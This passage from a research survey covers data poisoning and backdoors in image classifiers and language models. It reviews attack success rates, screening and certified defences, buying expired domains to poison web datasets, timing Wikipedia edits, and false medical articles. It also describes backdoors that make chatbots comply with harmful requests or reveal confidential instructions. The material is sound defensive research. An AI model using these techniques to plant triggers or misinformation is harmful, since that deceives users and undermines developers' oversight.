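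The claim that reviewers would approve these images rests on Turner and colleagues' own inspection of them.

### The re-test by Schwarzschild and colleagues

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, cite a survey in which 28 organisations worried more about data poisoning than about any other attack on machine learning. They checked how well the published attacks worked under common conditions. When they rebuilt each original experiment, the attacks succeeded between 69% and 92% of the time, but small, realistic changes to the experiments sharply reduced those rates.

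Several of the attacks had worked against old or unusual network designs, and some "transfer learning" experiments had fine-tuned a network on the same images used to pretrain it. With a standard training algorithm and randomly cropped and flipped images, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 51%, and that of Zhu and colleagues' attack fell from 88% to 19%. When the target photograph was flipped left to right, feature collision worked 7% of the time. An attacker who wants a camera to misread a real object could hardly expect the object to appear exactly as it does in his photograph.

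Some of the poison was also not very clean. Feature collision had turned one cat into something unrecognisable, and Zhu and colleagues' method had produced an extremely noisy airplane. For their benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues limited changes to 8 steps per pixel value, chose classes and targets at random, and ran 100 trials of each attack. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10, with a poison rate of 1% in the last three columns and between 0.1% and 1.6% in the rebuilt experiments:

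| Attack | Original set-up, rebuilt | Last layer trained, attacker knows the feature extractor | Last layer trained, attacker does not know it | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.33% |
| Convex polytope (Zhu and colleagues) | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.67% |
| Bullseye polytope, a later variant | not rebuilt | 85% | 8.5% | 2.33% |
| Clean-label backdoor (Turner and colleagues) | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.00% |
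| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.67% |
| Gradient matching | not rebuilt | not tested | not tested | 26% |

A network with 92% accuracy on ten classes gives any particular wrong label to slightly under 1% of images, so most of the results in the last column are close to those of an unpoisoned network. Gradient matching is the exception. Geiping and colleagues got a similar figure on the same benchmark, 30%, and raised it to 41% by designing the poison on six networks of three different types.

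The low score for Turner and colleagues' backdoor may partly reflect the benchmark's limit of 8 steps, which also applies to the trigger in the training images. The faintest trigger they tried changed pixels by 16. *HaS-Nets* (2020) reports another group's test of their image-generator version without such a strict limit. With a quarter of the target class poisoned, the backdoor worked on 93% of triggered CIFAR-10 images and 61% of triggered images from a clothing dataset. Milder changes failed on both datasets. The attack seems to work, but it needs either many poisoned images or changes that a careful reviewer might see.

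The re-test came from within the field, as its co-author Tom Goldstein had helped to invent feature collision and gradient matching. Later work has mostly confirmed the trade-off. According to *HalluProbe* (2026), which proposes a way to detect backdoors in models that handle both images and text, clean-label backdoors are generally weaker than those that use mislabelled images, but harder to notice.

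### Screening the training set

If the labels are correct, a client can look for poison in the network's internal representation instead. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a method that begins by training a network on all the data, poison included. For each label, the client collects the representations $R(x_i)$ of the images with that label, subtracts their average $\bar R$, and finds the direction $v$ in which they vary most. Each image gets an outlier score,

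$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar R)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

She deletes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network from scratch on the rest. This should work because the network learns to respond strongly to the trigger, so the poisoned images stand apart from the others. The same calculation on raw pixels did not find them.

In Tran and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, 250 mislabelled images were enough to create a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. After screening and retraining, the network's error rate on triggered images was within one percentage point of that of a network trained on clean data. To screen the data, the client has to guess the maximum number of poisoned images and delete one and a half times as many from every class, since she doesn't know which class is affected. With a guess of 250, she would delete 3,750 images across the ten classes to remove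 at most 250 poisoned ones.

The theory also indicates that screening is harder when a smaller share of a class is poisoned. If that share is at most $\varepsilon$ and the variance in any direction is at most $\sigma^2$, the proof requires the average poisoned and clean representations to be at least $\sigma\sqrt{6/\varepsilon}$ apart. This distance is about $11\sigma$ at 5% poison and $24\sigma$ at 1%.

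Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also start by training on the suspect data. They record the values in the last hidden layer for each training image, separate them by label, compress them to a few dimensions and divide each class into two clusters. The algorithm always produces two clusters, so the client has to decide whether one of them is poison. In a clean class, the two clusters tend to be similar in size, while a small, well-separated cluster is suspicious. The client can also retrain without that cluster and then classify its images with the new network. If the new network classifies most of the removed "speed limit" images as stop signs, they were probably mislabelled. In tests on digits, road signs and film reviews, more than 99% of the poison almost always ended up in its own cluster.

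Nearest-neighbour screening is better suited to feature collision. For each training image, the client finds the images closest to it in the representation and deletes the image if most of these neighbours have a different label. A poisoned dog image that collides with a fish image is surrounded by fish images, so its correct label differs from theirs and the client deletes it. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* lists this as a defence against both feature collision and the convex polytope attack.

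The spectral and clustering methods were designed for mislabelled poison and work less well when the labels are correct or the trigger is subtle. According to the overview, clustering fails on CIFAR-10 when the trigger is a single pixel. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poison images closely match triggered images in feature space, so the trigger never appears in the training set. Spectral screening of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, found none of the poison for most pairs of classes and nearly half for one pair, even though the researchers specified which class to examine.

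Gradient matching does not rely on collisions, and its poisoned images are spread out much like clean ones. Geiping and colleagues poisoned 2,000 of the 5,000 images in one CIFAR-10 class, then used an outlier filter to delete 500 images from that class. On average, the filter removed 248 poisoned images, while random deletion would have removed 200. Differentially private training, which adds noise so that no small group of examples can influence the network much, worked better. But reducing the attack's success rate to below 15% lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

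A client who finds a backdoor may try to repair the network, but average accuracy can again hide damage that checking each class separately would reveal. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) tested repairs of CIFAR-10 networks with clean-label backdoors, using a trusted 2% of the training data. One repair lowered overall accuracy by 2.05 points but lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class by 13.8 points. In another case, overall accuracy changed by only 0.01 points while accuracy on one class fell by 1.47 points.

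### Guarantees from splitting the data

Certified defences guarantee that a limited amount of poison cannot change an answer, whatever the poison looks like. In the best-known design, the client divides her training set into $k$ separate parts by a fixed rule, trains one network on each part and lets them vote. An added image goes into only one part, so it can change only one vote. If the winning label has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, then $r$ added images cannot change the result as long as

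$$n_1 - n_2 > 2r.$$

The factor of two is needed because a single vote that switches from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap between them by two. With 50 networks and a vote of 30 to 10, the answer is safe against any nine added images. The client can calculate this guarantee separately for each answer, without having to find the poisoned images.

More networks would allow larger margins, but each would have fewer images to learn from. Splitting CIFAR-10 into 50 parts leaves 1,000 training images per network, which lowers accuracy. Levine and Feizi introduced the method in 2020 as Deep Partition Aggregation. They could guarantee at least half of the test answers against more than 500 added images on handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. A guarantee against nine images would cover the one-image attack on dogs and fish if it carried over to that task, but nine is far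 below the 50 images that Shafahi and colleagues used for full retraining, the 300 in Turner and colleagues' faint-trigger attack or the 500 in the gradient-matching benchmark. The vote may well resist larger attacks in practice, but the client has no guarantee that it will.

### Nightshade and other artists' tools

Some people poison images to protect their own work. *Nightshade* (2023) describes a tool for artists who object to companies training image generators on their captioned pictures without permission. The tool might alter a picture of a dog, correctly captioned "dog", so that a generator's internal representation of it resembles that of a cat. A generator that trains on enough such pictures starts to draw cats when a user asks for dogs. This is feature collision aimed at a word instead of a single photograph. The paper reports that fewer than 100 poisoned images could corrupt a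 prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used generator. So few can be enough because even a huge dataset has relatively few pictures of most subjects. The paper's stated aim is to encourage companies to negotiate licences for training data.

Glaze, a related tool, alters an artist's pictures so that a generator fine-tuned on them learns a different style. Independent researchers have had trouble testing Glaze. *StyleGuard* (2025), which compares several protections against style copying, used a version written from the published description because the developers had not shared their code.

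Independent results so far are not encouraging for artists. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and PhotoGuard, and found that a generator could often still edit protected pictures realistically and as the user instructed. However, the experiment used an already trained generator, so it does not show whether altered pictures do harm during training.

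Detection is a more direct problem for Nightshade. LightShed, a system trained to recognise protected pictures, estimates the change a tool has made and subtracts it. Its developers reported in 2025 that it recognised Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) used LightShed to study pictures treated with Glaze, Nightshade or both. A company with such a detector could leave the altered pictures out of its training set, as many of the artists wanted, or clean them and train on them anyway.

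## False medical text in a web corpus and unchanged benchmark scores

An altered picture or a false article can harm a network only if it gets into the training data, and much of the research on poisoning assumes that it does. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that an outsider with little money and no inside knowledge could make sure that poisoned data gets into ten well-known image datasets, and often into datasets built from Wikipedia.

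### How outsiders' pages enter web datasets

For many large image datasets, the maintainer publishes only a list of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and every client downloads the images herself. Maintainers don't distribute copies because of copyright, privacy and the size of the datasets. LAION-5B, for instance, lists five billion images that would fill several hundred terabytes. The client therefore trains on whatever each address holds on the day she downloads it, which may differ from what the maintainer saw.

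When the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. In 2022, between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images in the ten datasets were on expired domains, and older datasets generally had more of them. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of any one of the ten for 60 dollars a year or less. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for 1,000 dollars.

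The buyer of a domain can't change the captions, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether changing the images alone was enough. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model that matches images with text. The model gave a chosen image the intended wrong label 60% of the time. With the same number of replaced images, they made a safety filter treat a chosen image as explicit more than 90% of the time. These rates are rough because they trained very few models. 60 dollars would buy control of far more images than they replaced.

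They also checked that people still download these datasets by buying six expired domains per dataset and logging the requests. Their server returned an error message instead of a picture. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Attackers can also poison Wikipedia by timing their edits. Developers train on copies of the encyclopedia that are published on a regular schedule, twice a month for English. Volunteers undo about half of all malicious edits within five minutes, but if an article is copied before they do, the false text stays in that copy permanently. From 18 months of edit records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have gotten into 6.5% of English articles. For the other languages they studied, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and they expect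 that Wikipedia would block anyone who tried this on a large scale, but an attacker targeting one subject needs only a few articles. The risk also depends on how much of a model's training data comes from Wikipedia, which supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but only 1.5% of The Pile, a more varied collection.

For image datasets, the remedy is to publish a hash of each picture, so that the client can discard any file that has changed since the maintainer indexed it. The maintainers of six datasets adopted this after Carlini and colleagues contacted them, and the researchers added a hash check to the most popular download program. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper still had no hashes. The check also discards usable images. One dataset from 2018 had 3.3 million images, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023,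 but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Website owners had presumably just resized or re-encoded most of the other 1.8 million.

Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimate would protect about 90% of articles from a single malicious edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each copy for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before publishing it. That would catch about 90% of vandalism instead of 50%. They told Wikipedia about the weakness and both remedies.

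None of this protects general web collections such as Common Crawl, a huge public archive that many developers use to train language models. A hash can show that a page has changed, but not that it was false from the start.

### One false token in 100,000

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, studied how training on false medical text affects a language model. They simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text used to train many models. In their supplement, they sort The Pile's 22 parts by how easily a stranger could add false medical text if someone collected the same data today. They class seven parts as vulnerable, including Common Crawl, GitHub and YouTube subtitles, because nobody reviews their contents thoroughly. Most of the medical terms in The Pile come from PubMed, the US government's library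 of medical research, but Common Crawl also contributes a significant share. They count Wikipedia as stable because of its volunteers, but acknowledge that a well-timed edit could get through.

The researchers chose 60 medical topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, these appeared more than 14 million times, in about 4.5% of The Pile's documents. They attacked some of the topics and kept the rest as controls. They used a commercial language model to write false articles that looked like research papers and contradicted accepted medical practice. The 50,000 articles, of about 600 tokens each, cost less than $100 to produce.

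Alber and colleagues trained their own models on text mixed with the false articles, and posted nothing online. They did not alter GPT-4 or Llama 2, although NYU Langone, the hospital system where the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann led the work, loosely describes the experiment as an attack on those models. The team's first models had 1.3 billion weights and trained on about 31 billion tokens. One was clean, and six were poisoned at rates of 0.5% or 1%. Later models had 4 billion weights and trained on about 105 billion tokens, with much less poison. Some experiments targeted only the topic of vaccines.

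To measure harm, the team gave each model the start of a sentence about an aspect of a topic, such as its symptoms, risks or treatment, and let the model continue. They read hundreds of these passages from the poisoned and clean models and judged whether each could harm a patient. The lowest poison rate that significantly increased the share of harmful passages was 0.001% of training tokens, in a model with 4 billion weights. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, reports a 4.8% increase at this rate but does not make clear whether this means percentage points.

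For a model of that size, 0.001% is about a million tokens, or roughly 1,750 articles, which would cost about $3.50 to write at the team's rates. The same share of 10 trillion training tokens would be about 170,000 articles and cost only a few hundred dollars. The attacker's main difficulty would be getting so many articles past the developer's filters. The experiment does not show whether a larger model would need the same share of poison, the same number of articles or something in between. For backdoors, the number of documents seems to matter more than the share.

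### Why the benchmarks missed it

The poisoned models scored as well as the clean ones on the public tests that researchers normally use to compare medical language models. Five of the tests were about medicine:

| Test | Task | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Answer questions from medical licensing exams | 1,273 |
| MedMCQA | Answer questions from Indian medical entrance exams | 4,183 |
| PubMedQA | Answer yes, no or maybe from a research abstract | 500 |
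| MMLU, clinical knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions | 272 |
| MMLU, professional medicine | Answer multiple-choice questions | 265 |

One reason is that the tests cover many topics, of which the poison targets only a few. MedMCQA covers more than 2,000 healthcare topics. Suppose 2% of the MedQA questions concern a poisoned topic and poisoning lowers the model's accuracy on them by 20 percentage points. Its total score then falls by only 0.4 points, while the standard error on 1,273 questions can be as large as 1.4 points.

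The multiple-choice format also hides errors. The researchers counted the answer with the highest probability as the model's choice. They averaged each answer's probability over every possible order of the answers, because language models tend to favour certain positions. The score drops only if a wrong answer becomes more probable than the right one, so a model can learn to give a false claim more probability without scoring lower. The falsehood in the poisoned articles may not be among the options at all. The model can still repeat it when writing freely. PubMedQA is an even weaker check on what a model has learned, since it supplies the abstract that contains the evidence.

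Models this small probably also score only slightly above chance on licensing exams. If so, they had little accuracy to lose, and their unchanged scores are weaker evidence that the poisoning is stealthy than unchanged scores from a model that normally passes would be.

However, this kind of poison is easier to find than a backdoor because it has no trigger. The researchers used plain openings that any patient or doctor might type, although the review article calls these prompts "adversarial". A client can find the harm by asking ordinary questions about the affected subjects and having a doctor check the answers.

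She would have to check many answers to be sure, though. Suppose a clean model gives harmful answers 10% of the time and the poisoned one 14.8%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a doctor would have to read about 580 answers from each model. The client also normally has no clean version to compare with, so she might well conclude that a model giving harmful answers about one time in seven was simply not very good. That conclusion could be enough in practice, since she should reject such a model for medical use whatever the cause.

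Alber and colleagues also tried three common ways of improving a finished model. They added an instruction to follow the best medical evidence, supplied a relevant PubMed abstract with each question, and fine-tuned a poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions with their answers. None significantly reduced the harm. But these models had no training in following instructions or using supplied text well, so the first two methods might work better on a modern chatbot.

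### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

The researchers then tried to catch harmful answers as the model produced them. Their method uses a knowledge graph, a database of facts in which each entry links two concepts by a relation, such as a drug that "may treat" a disease. They started with BIOS, a graph compiled automatically from PubMed. After removing synonyms, they had 21,706 concepts and 416,302 facts.

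GPT-4 extracts the medical claims from an answer and writes each one as two concepts and the relation between them. A small language model trained on PubMed searches then finds the closest concepts and relation in the graph, so that "lung cancer" matches "lung carcinoma". If the graph contains the resulting fact, the claim passes. If not, the program flags it as possibly harmful. Because the graph has almost no negative facts, the program checks a negated claim by looking up its positive form. For example, it accepts the statement that aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke because it does not find "aspirin may treat hemorrhagic stroke" in the graph.

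This screening caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of those two figures, was 85.7%.

These results are less impressive than they look. The supplement also reports that the program judged 78.1% of all passages correctly. The figures are consistent only if about 71 of every 100 test passages were harmful. In that case, the program caught about 66 of those 71 but also flagged about 16 of the 29 harmless ones. Flagging every passage would have given an F1 score of about 83%.

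In ordinary use, most answers should be harmless, so most of the flagged answers would be false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 answers were harmful and the program made errors at the same rates as in the test, it would catch 92 of the harmful answers and also flag about 510 harmless ones. A hospital could hardly block about 600 answers in 1,000, but it could mark the doubtful claims for a doctor to look up.

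Most of the errors seem to come from turning prose into three-part claims and from facts that the graph lacks. The lookup had an F1 score of 99.3% on claims taken directly from the graph, some of which the researchers had scrambled to make them false. They also tried a much larger medical vocabulary maintained by the US National Institutes of Health, but it matched only about 11% of the harmless claims because it mostly lists synonyms. The program would also classify a true finding as false if it were too new to be in the graph.

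The approach still has an advantage over the backdoor searches in earlier sections, because it requires neither the model's weights nor any knowledge of who poisoned the model. It also handles deliberate falsehoods and accidental errors in the same way.

### Edited weights and poisoned fine-tuning

Someone who can alter a model's weights can insert false medical facts without publishing any articles. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, did this by changing about 1.1% of the weights, all in one layer. They tested 1,025 false statements on models with 6 to 8 billion weights. The edited models repeated the falsehoods when the researchers reworded the question or asked about related matters, which suggests that the models had not merely memorised a sentence. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through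 Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that PoisonGPT, the tampered model on Hugging Face, came from a similar technique.

Han and colleagues found that the tampering did not change the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text. Like a held-out test score, perplexity is an average over many examples, so a few altered facts hardly affect it. Questions about the altered facts did reveal the tampering. After the researchers inserted falsehoods related to US medical licensing exam questions, the model changed its answer to 36% of those questions. Han and colleagues suggest that a client could also compare a hash of her copy with the original publisher's, but like a digital signature, this would only catch tampering by outsiders.

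Poisoned fine-tuning has cruder effects. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025), Yang, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on patient notes paired with harmful advice. GPT-4o recommended vaccination for 99.5% of patients after clean fine-tuning and 20.4% after poisoned fine-tuning. The share of cases in which it recommended a dangerous drug combination rose from 0.5% to 60.2%.

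Yang and colleagues call the differences on medical benchmarks negligible, which is fair for only one of their three attacks, the one that made the model recommend unnecessary diagnostic tests. The model poisoned against vaccines scored 69.9% on MedMCQA, against 73.6% for its clean counterpart. The model poisoned to recommend dangerous drug combinations scored 61.2% on PubMedQA, against 67.7% for its clean counterpart. Both gaps are more than three standard errors, so a client who also had the clean model could have detected either one, but to a client with only the poisoned model, its score would have looked respectable.

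The weights gave a clearer sign. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights, by training small adapters on data that was 0%, 50% or 100% poisoned. The adapters' largest weights tended to be larger when more of the data was poisoned. Shrinking those weights reduced one attack's success rate from 100% to 72% but did much less against others. Unusually large weights may be a useful warning sign at such high poison rates, though they are unlikely to reveal poisoning at a rate of 0.001%, and a client would need to know what weights to expect from clean training on similar data.

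### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison a dataset. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now returned different images. In one, they found a single match, owned by a speculator who showed advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but could examine only a sample of the domains with altered images. Documented attempts to influence training data from outside are rare, apart from those of artists who alter their own pictures.

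The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, which is unrelated to the newspaper. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes it as about 150 websites that mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts its output at over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Pulse Z cites a lower estimate of about 6,000 articles a day for that year, rising later to as many as 23,000 a day. The sites have few readers; The Decoder reports fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them.

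Because there were many articles and few readers, researchers suspected that the articles were really meant for software. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, named the tactic "LLM grooming" in February 2025. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, its researchers described only a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat propaganda.

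A month later, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots with 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the network's claims in about a third of their answers. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), a later academic audit put 13 prompts to four chatbots, from locations in two cities. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to websites linked to the Kremlin. The two results are hard to compare because the prompts differed, NewsGuard also tested six chatbots that the audit left out, and the companies may have changed their products in between. Both tests were small, so neither reliably estimates what ordinary users see.

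Neither result is strong evidence about data poisoning. Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question and add the pages they find to the model's input, so a false page can influence the answer without changing the model's weights. The company can end this influence at once by blocking the site. A falsehood that the model learned in training stays in the weights and can appear even when web search is off, usually without a link to its source. To stop it from appearing, the company would have to retrain the model or filter its answers.

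Reports on Pravda often blur the distinction between training data and retrieved data. Meduza's article is titled *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), but the NewsGuard passage it quotes refers to "retrieved data". The Alliance for Securing Democracy asserts that the articles end up in the training data of major chatbots, but its evidence is the chatbots' answers. When a chatbot links to a Pravda site, it most likely just found the page by searching.

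A model could certainly learn from these articles. If each of the 3.6 million articles had 600 tokens, they would make up about 0.02% of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, or twenty times the lowest rate that caused harm in Alber and colleagues' experiment. But the network mostly republishes other people's texts, and developers usually remove duplicates and low-quality pages before training. Its articles also cover many subjects, so the share devoted to any one false story would be far smaller.

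Researchers could get better evidence by testing the models with web search switched off, preferably comparing versions trained before and after the Pravda network expanded. Even then, a model might have learned the same story from the Russian media that Pravda copies. A developer could determine whether Pravda's pages were responsible by training two models, one with those pages and one without, as Alber and colleagues did with their false medical articles. None of the reports on Pravda describes such a test, and none shows that its articles have changed the weights of a commercial model.

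## A few hundred documents in a language model's pretraining data

Alber and colleagues measured their false medical articles as a share of all training tokens, and earlier researchers on poisoned pretraining did the same. A share seems the natural measure because clean text should dilute the poison. If an attack's success depends on that share, the attacker must write more when a developer trains on more text. But if a fixed number of documents is enough to poison a model, extra text gives no protection, and the attacker has more places to put his documents.

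In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) measured poison as a percentage of the training data. They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into chatbots in two common stages: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and preference training on pairs of answers, one better than the other. Three of their four attacks were backdoors that made the model write gibberish, repeat its confidential instructions or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and made the model favour certain products or misstate certain facts.

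All the attacks except the backdoor for harmful requests still had a measurable effect on the finished chatbots. That backdoor left the models no less safe than clean ones, although their answers to triggered prompts often broke down. The gibberish backdoor was the strongest, working on up to 100% of triggered prompts. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones. The attack worked about as well at a poison rate of 0.01% and was still effective at 0.001%, or a million tokens.

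At the scale of today's largest models, even 0.1% of the training data is a lot of text, about 10 billion tokens out of 10 trillion. Zhang and colleagues considered 0.1% practical because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their data source. An attacker who made all the well-timed edits that Carlini and colleagues thought possible would control roughly 0.27% of that source, although Wikipedia would probably block the attacker long before then. Zhang and colleagues also trained every model on the same amount of text, so their results could not show whether the percentage or the number of poisoned tokens mattered.

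### The same few documents in 72 models

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data by fixing the number and varying the amount of clean text. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found to make good use of a given amount of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text, giving eight combinations of model and dataset. They trained each combination three times with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, for a total of 72 models.

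The researchers chose a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish when the trigger appears, because they could measure this behaviour during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text followed by the trigger and random tokens, and the researchers scattered these documents at random through the training data.

Their measure was perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, it is

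$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Souly and colleagues let each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the average perplexity of the continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success, because by then the text was noticeably worse.

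The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the data for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% of the data for the largest one. The largest model was therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean text per poisoned document as the 600-million-weight model, but this made little difference. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in each model, after a similar number of poisoned documents, most consistently when there were 500 in total.

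Gibberish is a simple behaviour for a model to learn, and users can easily notice it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publishers could still use such a trigger on their web pages to stop chatbots from using the content. But the gibberish result does not show that 250 documents would also teach a model something subtler.

### Switching to German, and the number of training steps

Souly and colleagues therefore tried a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. Its developers had published copies from many points during its training, so Souly and colleagues could resume training halfway through with poisoned data added instead of starting again each time. They measured how often the attack succeeded (the attack success rate), how often the model stayed in English on ordinary prompts, and how often it stayed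 in English on prompts containing a phrase that merely resembled the trigger.

At poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, attacks had similar success rates against models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples. The amount of clean text seen beforehand also mattered little. Copies of Pythia saved about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and almost at the end all learned the backdoor within four batches made up entirely of poisoned examples.

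The number of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch did matter. A training program adjusts the weights once per batch, which for Pythia is 1,024 examples. When each poisoned batch contained more poisoned examples, the model needed more of them in total to learn the behaviour. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. Putting a hundred poisoned examples in one batch instead of in separate batches reduces the number of adjustments they contribute to from a hundred to one.

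If they are right, it is easier to see why the size of the dataset has so little effect. Suppose $N$ poisoned documents fall at random among $S$ training steps. The expected number of steps that include at least one of them is

$$S\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^{N}\right],$$

which is almost exactly $N$ when $S$ is much larger than $N$. For 250 documents and 100,000 steps, it is 249.7. More clean text adds more steps, but the number of steps with poison stays the same.

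The explanation does not account for why the clean steps between poisoned ones fail to erase the backdoor. A likely reason is that clean text does not contain the trigger, so training on it does little to change the model's response to the trigger. The number of steps also cannot be the only factor, since four steps were enough when every example in the batch was poisoned. Those four steps used about 4,000 poisoned examples, so more poisoned examples per step can apparently make up for fewer steps. Souly and colleagues present the explanation as a hypothesis for further study.

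Standard tests did not reveal the backdoor. On eight common benchmarks, the poisoned Pythia never scored more than one percentage point below the clean one, and it scored slightly higher on four of them.

### Poison in the fine-tuning data

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the poison was in the fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open chatbot with 8 billion weights, so that it would refuse harmful requests except when they contained the trigger. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The formula they fitted to the results is

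$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}},$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, an attacker who faces 100,000 examples instead of 1,000 needs only three or four additional poisoned ones for the same success rate. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so it is better to treat this one as a summary of the data than as a law.

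They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. For the switch to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples succeeded more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The number needed depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. When they raised the rate sixteenfold, the number needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. An attacker who doesn't know the developer's settings therefore can't know exactly how many examples are needed.

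A client who compared benchmark scores might even have preferred a poisoned model. Souly and colleagues tested a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. On a set of easy science questions, it scored 75%, against 50% for a model fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples. Both scored far below the original Llama's 95%, partly because the fine-tuning data had taught them to answer in sentences instead of choosing a letter. Each score comes from 100 questions, but the gap between the two fine-tuned models is too large to be chance.

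### What clean training removes

After pretraining, developers train a model further in several stages, called post-training, and a backdoor can harm users only if it survives them. When Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia on clean web text, the attack success rate declined slowly. In one run it fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further reduction took longer than the last. Models poisoned with different mixtures lost the backdoor at different speeds, even though the attack had at first worked almost perfectly on all of them, and the researchers could not explain the differences. Clean training also helped the attacker in one way, because the model soon stopped reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger, making it less likely that anyone would set off the backdoor by accident.

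Fine-tuning against the unwanted behaviour was much faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers. This cut the attack success rate almost to zero for Pythia, and 100 such examples cut it to below 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A developer could write these examples without knowing the trigger, but would have to know that the unwanted behaviour was answering in German.

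Clean preference training can have a similar effect. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested a backdoor, introduced during supervised fine-tuning, that made models comply with harmful requests. After preference training on clean harmlessness data, an automatic scoring model gave similar scores to answers to prompts with and without the trigger, at all three model sizes tested.

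In each of these cases, and for the harmful-request backdoor of Zhang and colleagues, the clean data directly addressed the behaviour that the backdoor changed. Safety training covers harmful requests because developers expect them. It may be less effective against behaviours they don't anticipate, such as repeating confidential instructions or favouring one brand of printer. Those attacks survived in Zhang and colleagues' models.

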